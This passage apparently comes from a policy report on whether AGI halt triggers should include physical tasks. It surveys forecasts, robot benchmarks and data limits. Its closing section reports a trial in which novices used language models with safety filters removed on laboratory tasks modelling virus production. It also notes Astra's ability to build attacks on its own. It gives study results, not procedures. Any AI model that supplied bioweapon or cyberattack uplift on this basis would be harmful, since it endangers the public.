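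A perfect score on either test would not show that AI could replace the people who do these jobs. Both tests provide all the necessary information at the start and allow no questions, whereas a lawyer may have to talk to a client before knowing which document to write. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI scores highly, workers will delegate more to it and spend more time checking the results. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" seems to require more autonomy than that.

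### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing that week. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also expected that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

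OpenAI itself made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI a poorly defined term and, at best, irrelevant marketing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did call Astra AGI, but he had also said AGI arrived in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

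The main reply in these reports was about how well Astra handles unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs a test called ARC-AGI-3 that puts AI agents into small games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. ARC Prize said the result was not proof of AGI because its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

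As these outlets report them, neither Brockman's remarks nor ARC Prize's reply mentions physical work. ARC Prize's point about the real world comes closest, but it would apply equally to an office. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's strengths as computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. In one demonstration, Astra designed a circuit board, but someone else would have to manufacture it. Hindustan Times and Business Standard both quote the charter's definition, yet Brockman and ARC Prize argued as if "most economically valuable work" meant work on a computer.

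If the definition refers to whole jobs, it excludes Astra however good it is at desk work, because only 37% of jobs can be done from home by Dingel and Neiman's estimate. If it refers to tasks, it could include Astra, but the standard would be high. If a fifth of the work in on-site jobs doesn't require a body, desk work makes up about 57% of all work by wages, and a system would have to outperform people at about 88% of that desk work to reach half of the total. The scores that Business Standard reports don't come close to showing that Astra can do this. It got 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows.

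Brockman's announcement did not oblige OpenAI to stop anything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, observes that the US government review Brockman cited is voluntary and does not clear models for release, and that Europe has no check before release. OpenAI restricted Astra under its own threshold for cyberattacks, which is closer to a consequence test and which a system can cross without a body. According to the company, Astra is its first model able to find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself, so only a small group of vetted users can use its most dangerous capabilities.

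The principles that Altman published in 2026 also give AGI less prominence in OpenAI's stated aims, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods in which it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. That condition applies whatever share of economically valuable work a system can do.

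## Forecasting questions with and without physical tasks

Forecasts can give a rough idea of how much earlier a halt trigger would take effect if it left out physical tasks. If forecasters expect AI to master cognitive work in 2028 and physical work in 2033, for example, the difference would be about five years. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a pair of questions, only one of which requires a robot, that opened in 2020 on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In October 2026 their median dates were about three years apart, but the questions also differ in other ways.

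### The two Metaculus questions

The question without a robot asks about "weakly general AI". An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, sets four requirements that a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with the system and try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
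- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

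A single system must do all four tasks and be able to talk about what it is doing, so a developer cannot qualify by combining four specialised programs.

The question about the "first general AI system" sets requirements that at least some people can meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces most of them. The Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges can send images and audio and choose questions designed to expose a machine. The system must also average at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, and score at least 75% in each subject. A summary on Longterm Wiki adds that the system must solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt.

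The physical requirement is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The system receives suitable actuators and the same kind of written instructions a person would use. It has to work autonomously, but it needs to succeed only once.

In August 2025, the median forecast was 19 April 2027 for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and July 2032 for its *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The table compares these medians with three later pairs, the last from the Metaculus list of late October 2026.

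| Reading | Weakly general AI (no robot) | First general AI system (robot) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 3 months |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 7 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap between the two median dates shrank by more than two years in eleven months. Progress in robotics may explain part of this, but the medians did not move as one would expect if it were the only cause. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median for the question without a robot moved nine months later, while the median for the question with one moved eight months earlier. From July to October, the first moved about one year earlier and the second about two years earlier.

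These dates can also change by far more than the gap between them. The median forecast for weakly general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about the year before The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question was still open in October 2026.

The gap also depends on the speed of progress, which the medians don't show. In the October figures, the dates by which forecasters gave a 25% chance were 18 months apart, while the dates by which they gave a 75% chance were nearly seven years apart (November 2029 and October 2036). Excluding physical tasks could therefore make little difference if AI advances quickly and a large difference if it advances slowly.

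The lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, about a month before the reading. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions. Forecasters could also reasonably think that a qualifying system already exists, because the early version of the question counts the date on which someone first publicly describes a system that later proves to qualify.

### Why the gap does not measure the exclusion

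A direct measure of the robot requirement's effect would compare the robot question with the same question minus the model car. Metaculus instead compares it with a question that has different and mostly easier tests. Let *W* be the date when AI meets the requirements for weakly general AI, *C* the date when it meets all the non-physical requirements for the first general AI system, and *R* the date when it can assemble the car. The robot question resolves at the later of *C* and *R*, so the gap between the two questions is max(*C*, *R*) − *W*. The robot requirement adds only max(*C*, *R*) − *C*.

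Suppose *W* is 2027, *C* is 2029 and *R* is 2030. The gap between *W* and *R* is three years, but removing the car would bring the date forward by only one, from *R* to *C*. If AI could assemble the car before it could pass two hours of hostile questioning, removing the car would make no difference. The gap could also be smaller than the effect of removing the car, because *W* could fall after *C* if developers lose interest in Montezuma's Revenge, which only the first question includes.

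Assembling the model car is also only a small part of physical work. A robot that assembles one kit on a bench, once, may be unable to load a dishwasher reliably, and nursing or roofing would be much harder. Leaving out all physical work, as many treaty definitions would, could therefore move the date when AI meets the definition earlier by more years than leaving out the model car does on Metaculus.

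Different groups of forecasters can give different dates even under the same criteria. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the robot question called *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which has shown an expected date in 2036. This date is an average, which a few very late predictions can make later, so it is not directly comparable with a Metaculus median.

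### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two definitions that both include physical work. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

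An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet the researchers' median dates for occupations are decades later than those for tasks, as they were in previous surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024, published in September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

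The 2023 figures come from a survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The newest figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. They are older than their publication date suggests, because AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before many of the systems people were debating in 2026 existed.

In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants received the question about tasks and others the question about occupations, so no individual researcher necessarily contradicted themselves. But chance differences between two large groups would not plausibly produce a gap of 56 years, and physical work cannot explain it because both definitions include all of it. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't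 know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think about whether society would give the job to a machine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The definition given to respondents requires only that such machines *could* be built, but respondents working through a long questionnaire may well have read deployment into it too. Someone who expects people to go on preferring human judges or priests would then give a very late date, even if they thought machines would soon be able to do those jobs.

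Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even within a single definition. That shift is several times the October 2026 gap on Metaculus, and the difference between "every task" and "every occupation" is about 18 times the Metaculus gap.

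There is no agreed way to combine the two sets of answers either. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* calculates that treating them as answers to the same question gives a median of 2073 for the 2023 survey. A drafter who cited the survey as evidence of when a broad trigger might take effect could therefore choose 2047, 2073 or 2116 without changing which physical tasks the trigger includes.

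### A narrower definition with a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system but leaves out physical work, and its forecast date is later than the one AI Impacts gets for AI that can do every task. In spring 2026, it asked its panel of experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it did. The experts' median date was 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

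The condition "before 2100" makes the date look earlier. The experts' median probability that the panel would agree by then was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it shows that the date with an overall chance of 50% is later than 2050.

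The two results are hard to reconcile. A machine that met AI Impacts' definition would already do every desk task better and more cheaply than people, so it would have the abilities the institute requires. Only its commercial release and the panel's agreement could take longer. Yet the surveys, taken at face value, imply that excluding physical tasks would delay the date from 2042 to 2050 or later.

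Some delay is plausible, because people can disagree for a long time about whether a system counts as AGI, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists had to predict one another's opinions as well as technical progress. Critics found an error connected with this kind of framing in one of the panel's earlier questions, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report in response.

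AI Impacts and the institute also questioned different groups of people. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and AI Impacts thinks that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The institute questions a standing panel repeatedly over three years. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do.

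The surveys took place about 16 months apart, but it isn't clear in which direction this should shift the results. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the forecasters it tracked moved their AGI dates later over the course of 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

Forecasts also differ widely when their definitions leave out physical work. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of it by 2034, 16 years before the institute's median. He forecasts deployment separately, giving a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

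An October 2026 survey by the technology publication Cybernews gave an even earlier date. It asked 103 researchers about AGI, meaning a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. The sample is small, and "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower standard than the institute's.

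The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, sets a higher standard without adding physical tasks. Its milestone, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The institute compares AI with a professional at the 90th percentile, so an AI could meet the institute's standard and be worse than the best people in each field. A forecast for either definition therefore depends on how good the AI must be as well as whether it must do physical tasks.

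| Definition | Do physical tasks count? | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | No | Metaculus users, October 2026 | 2027 |
| AGI in the Cybernews survey | No | 103 researchers, October 2026 | In three to five years |
| First general AI system | One assembly task | Metaculus users, October 2026 | 2030 |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | Scott Alexander | 2034 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes, all | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
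| AGI by agreement of the panel | No | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Full automation of labor | Yes, all | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 for definitions that exclude physical tasks, and from 2042 to 2098 for those that include all of them. The choice of respondents, the wording and the required standard can each affect the date more than the exclusion does, so the difference between two rows does not show how many years the exclusion accounts for.

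### Asking about the interval directly

Forecasters could estimate the effect of excluding physical tasks much better if a survey changed only that part of the definition. A researcher could randomly split respondents into two groups, ask both about the same standard of performance, and add "including physical tasks" to one group's question. Alternatively, the researcher could ask each person how long after AI masters the cognitive tasks it will master the physical ones. This would also show whether respondents give dates in an impossible order.

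Metaculus already has a question of this second kind, though it asks about superintelligence instead of physical skill. In October 2026 its forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after the first weakly general AI. Adding that interval to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can assemble a model car. This date is rough because it comes from adding medians, and only 357 people had answered the interval question, compared with roughly 1,900 for the model car question. But if that order is right, a halt trigger that required assembling the model car would take effect after superintelligence had arrived.

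## Household tasks for robots and Moravec's paradox

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a much broader test of physical skill than Metaculus' test, which involves a single model car. Robots had just boxed and played soccer at a tournament in Beijing, and he thought people would rather have robots that did chores. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* sets 15 household tasks in five events, and Holson demonstrated the tasks himself.

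### The Robot Olympics

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange by hand |
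| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

A general-purpose robot could win a medal by completing the task just once, without human control and in no more than ten times Holson's time. The attempt had to be shown in an uncut video at normal speed.

Holson picked tasks he thought existing methods could not manage. The usual method was learning from demonstration, in which a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers train a neural network to copy the movements. By his account, robots trained this way had no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers and no sense of touch, and were precise only to within about one to three centimetres. That is precise enough to fold a towel but did not seem sufficient to turn a key.

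The robotics company Physical Intelligence published its attempt three months later, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). It started with a model based on its π0.6, already trained on a wide range of robot tasks, and fine-tuned it for each task by training it further on examples of that task. Most tasks took less than nine hours of new data, and turning a sock inside out took about eight. The company claimed gold in three events and silver in the other two.

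The company's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task, on average. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary image-and-text model with no earlier training on robots, which never completed a task and got only 9% of the way. These are the company's own figures, and it says it could have done more to raise the success rate.

Physical Intelligence did not solve two of the gold tasks because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules forbid. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, a count that seems to include the orange. The gold for the key is also generous, because Holson had wanted someone to drop a keyring into the robot's hand and the robot to work the right key into position without putting it down,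 whereas this robot picked its key up off a table. His second list of challenges, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, still shows the one-handed version as unclaimed, along with the shirt, the orange and the self-closing push door. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that a Chinese company has since peeled an orange without tools, though this seems to rest on the company's word.

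Even with these deductions, the results came about 15 months sooner than Holson expected. He had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, but he told Scientific American that he now thinks they are at least six years away.

### Moravec's observation and its explanation

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, described the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard and perhaps impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

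Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain "a billion years of experience" of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people have not yet mastered it. Reasoning therefore feels hard even though it is not hard in itself, and picking up a cup feels easy because so much of the brain has evolved to do that kind of thing.

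Physical Intelligence adds that people cannot explain their physical skills. A programmer can write down the rules of chess, but a violin student with an expert's instructions still has to practise. For the same reason, the web contains very little about how to move an arm when scrubbing a pan. The company concludes that scarce data explains Moravec's paradox. If so, the lag is temporary, because a skill stops being hard for machines once somebody has recorded enough examples of it.

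### Whether the paradox can predict anything

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it properly would mean taking a fair sample of tasks and rating how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly those where people and machines differ. They don't draw lessons about AI from tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as identifying future hit songs.

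Suppose a sample has 25 tasks that are easy for both people and machines, 25 that are hard for both, 25 that are easy only for people and 25 that are easy only for machines. Knowing that a task is hard for people then doesn't help predict whether it is hard for machines. But if researchers ignore the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the other 50 fit Moravec's paradox perfectly.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* likewise attributes the paradox to the way people remember surprising cases. It offers protein folding as a counterexample, calling it difficult for both humans and computers. That example no longer holds, since AlphaFold now predicts protein structures better than any person can, as one would expect from the paradox.

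A halt trigger concerns work that people can already do, so it needs a smaller sample than "all tasks", one that excludes forecasting hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts. Moravec's paradox may describe the remaining tasks fairly well, though nobody has measured that either.

Moravec's paradox has a mixed record as a forecast. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until neural networks made object recognition much better in 2012 and 2013. Robots have also become much better at running. A humanoid robot completed a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Machines have made great progress in both areas Moravec named, perception and mobility. Most people who cite the paradox today are talking about manipulation,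 which his sentence does not mention.

However, a race course is much easier for a robot than a stranger's house. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two roboticists whether Atlas and Digit, among the most respected humanoids, could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, answered "Not reliably". Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left the maker of Atlas, didn't think the problem was totally solved.

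Narayanan thinks the more important distinction is between closed tasks, which have fixed rules and conditions, and open ones. This distinction fits the evidence better than Moravec's does. It groups chess with the half-marathon and separates both from unfamiliar staircases, and it also fits the poor results on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which involve no robots. But it gives no way to predict when machines will master open tasks. Narayanan warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in computer vision.

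### Scarce data

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. Training a robot requires video paired with the robot's own motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of amounted to about one year. Companies had collected it in somewhat less than a year, so at that rate they would need roughly 100,000 years to match the amount of data used to train language models.

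The answer depends almost entirely on the rate of collection. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* says that Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of data in a year for its first model, which fits Goldberg's figure. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI later collected more than 100,000 hours in a year. The last two rows of the table are invented.

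| Who collects | Hours a year | Years to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, first model | 10,000 | 87,600 |
| Scale AI | 100,000 | 8,760 |
| 50,000 people steering robots for 2,000 hours each | 100 million | 9 |
| 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 730 million | 1.2 |

Fifty thousand operators would be expensive, but governments and large companies have employed more people than that on a single project. The last row is circular, since nobody will buy 100,000 robots until they are useful. Goldberg's solution is to use conventional engineering to build robots that do one job well, sell them, and learn from the data they collect. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. But all of that data is about packages, and a general-purpose robot also needs varied data.

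Goldberg does not expect cheaper sources of data to fill the gap soon. Simulation works for walking and backflips but poorly for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. A recent claim by the company Figure suggests that he may be too pessimistic about learning from people. Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, but only 9% without its data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

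It is also uncertain whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg thinks they will need more, because physical skill is more complex. The Robot Olympics gives some reason to think otherwise, since a broadly trained model learned most new tasks from less than nine hours of examples per task.

### Touch, timing and reliability

People adjust their grip by feel, and most robots can't. Roboticists have known for more than 40 years how to control the force of a robot arm on one well-understood task, such as drawing on a whiteboard without crushing the pen. They program the arm to behave as if it had a spring in it. The method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings, so it doesn't carry over to a new kitchen. Newer learning methods mostly teach robots which positions to move through. Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that videos and human demonstrations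 lack much of the information needed to control force.

Cameras can replace touch to a surprising extent. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, but a camera on the wrist shows the knife bending and the bread flattening, and the model learns to adjust its movements. Holson had assumed that the sandwich and the key would require force sensing. But Kuindersma, Hurst and Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that such workarounds will not be enough for a robot that can do everything around the house.

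Robots also have to act in time. Moving slowly avoids many problems with force, which is partly why Atlas handles car parts slowly even though it runs gracefully. But slowness does not help with catching an egg, a task on Holson's second list. Delays inside the robot also cause problems. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) notes that a robot may drop things when its cameras and arms get out of sync. A robot controlled by a large language model may also have to stand still while the model computes the next command.

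The hardest requirement is to succeed nearly every time. A robot that performs 500 operations a day fails 240 times at a success rate of 52% and five times at 99%. Holson told Scientific American that the sock task might not work on a different table, in different light or with a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Research on these models partly supports him. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that they are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) argues that, because several conditions can change at once, high scores on familiar tasks do not establish that a robot can cope with new ones.

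### Hardware and safety

Roboticists disagree about how much of the lag is due to the robots' bodies. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that the hardware is exceptional, because a person steering one of today's robots can do a great deal with it. A press trial of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, was less encouraging. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO throughout, yet it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Because a person was in control, a lack of machine intelligence cannot explain the result.

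Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan. It also reports that the best robot hands now match human dexterity.

Safety may hold back humanoids more than other designs. A two-legged robot needs fast, powerful movements to stay upright, and it falls over if it loses power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Holson prefers a robot with a wheeled base, arms and a head, which can't climb stairs but is less likely to fall on a child.

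### How language models help robots

Google DeepMind introduced vision-language-action models in 2023. To build one, developers start with a model trained on text and images from the web. They add a component that produces motor commands, then train the whole system on recordings that combine camera images, an instruction and the movements a robot made in response. They can then fine-tune it for one task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a newer model from Physical Intelligence that joins a language model with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to an action component with 860 million.

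The web training teaches the model facts that would take years to cover with robot recordings. When somebody says "I'm thirsty", the model can connect the words with a drink and the drink with an object on the counter. The robot recordings teach it what text leaves out, such as how to close a gripper around a glass.

Physical Intelligence's comparison removed the robot training and kept the web training, and the success rate fell to zero. To measure how much the web training contributes, it would have to remove that and keep the robot training. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes the best evidence that broad training helps, which comes from the Toyota Research Institute. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, a model with broad training matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

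Some of the apparent understanding is shallow. If the red cup is always on the left during training, a model can learn to reach left when it hears "red cup" and score well without identifying the cup. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) removed such shortcuts from a simulated picking test, and success rates dropped sharply. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that the approach is doomed because it doesn't build in physics. Developers of π0.7 report early signs that it can recombine skills it learned separately. If that holds up outside their own tests, engineers will not have to demonstrate every chore from scratch.

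### Robots at the end of 2026

Rivière and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, reviewed the evidence on particular tasks instead of relying on the most impressive videos. Autonomous robots already deliver food and move goods around warehouses. Results were much more uneven for tasks that involve handling objects.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items of different weight and fragility | In commercial use |
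| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Severe limits even in the laboratory |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Severe limits even in the laboratory |
| Assembling unfamiliar IKEA furniture | Only fragments demonstrated |

Warehouse robots pick items successfully more than 99% of the time because a company can design the building around them. Elsewhere, the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and rooms without retraining. Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to use its key, and nobody has shown it opening a lock it wasn't trained on. Folding laundry and tidying were the exceptions among household tasks, since Physical Intelligence's models had done both in homes they weren't trained in.

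Test scores vary widely with the setting. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports that the best method scored 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of short manipulation tasks. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which simulates a thousand household activities, the best team finished only 12.4% of tasks. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), contrasts that result with scores on OSWorld, a test of office-style computer tasks, which rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of people.

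The comparison is suggestive but imprecise, because nobody has matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty. It also does not show how fast robotics is progressing. The Robot Olympics may be a better guide to that.

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis released a test of how well nine general AI models could operate a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, while GPT-6 Astra scored 46. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine models got full marks for moving around a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack in total. Robot models trained on demonstrations might well do better, but general models like the ones tested would set off a cognitive trigger first.

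Home robots often still need a person's help. 1X's NEO does basic chores by itself, and its owner can book a 1X employee to control it remotely for other chores. 1X uses these sessions as training data, so its customers are helping to close the data gap Goldberg describes.

### How long the lag could last

Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Goldberg told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that he did not expect robots to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years, and he called the skilled trades very safe. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so he disagrees with the optimists mostly about timing.

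Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He reasons that language models can already plan long sequences of actions, so robots should quickly become capable of complex work once they can perform each movement reliably. Tedrake also favours large-scale data collection, but gives no such date and says robots are still bad.

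Most of these people have a commercial interest in their answer. Nvidia sells chips for training robots, and Ambi sells machines built with the conventional engineering that Goldberg recommends. Waymo's history supports the slower forecasts. Its cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. But Holson knew that history when he set his challenges, and he still overestimated how long the demonstrations would take.

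The two camps are partly predicting different things. Brooks's prediction is about profitable humanoids, so a wheeled robot with two good arms could transform warehouses and kitchens without proving him wrong. The timeline depends mainly on how much new data each additional task and setting requires. The 100,000-year figure will matter very little if broad training keeps reducing that amount, but if each step towards reliability still takes ten times as much data, even large fleets will need a long time to collect it.

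### A trigger that waits for robots

If AI masters cognitive work in 2028 and Brooks is right, a trigger that also requires useful humanoids could not take effect before late 2035, at least seven years later. Until then, developers could keep building more capable disembodied systems, and the trigger would offer no protection even if those systems could do serious harm through people.

On Huang's timetable, robots would arrive at about the same time as the cognitive skills, so requiring physical tasks would hardly change the date. But a trigger that included those tasks would give little warning. Physical Intelligence said its robot failed to hang a shirt because the gripper was too wide, and planned to fix this in the next version of the hardware. A system can therefore stay just below a physical threshold for months, then cross it when someone fits a narrower gripper, without any advance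 in AI.

Drafters would also have to say what counts as doing the task. If a trigger used Holson's rules, under which one good video is enough, several household tasks would have counted as done by the end of 2025. None of them would have counted if the trigger had required 99% reliability in unfamiliar homes.

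## People and robots that act on a model's instructions

An AI without a body doesn't need to wait for better robots if people will do the physical work for it. Amodei relies partly on this when he argues that superhuman AI could do harm without a body. But people who act for an AI may lack the skill, work slowly, refuse, or get caught. Of these limits, researchers have tested skill most carefully.

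### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use the web and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other half had only the web. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models but none in laboratory techniques.

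The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, because many researchers worry that AI could give untrained people this kind of skill. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

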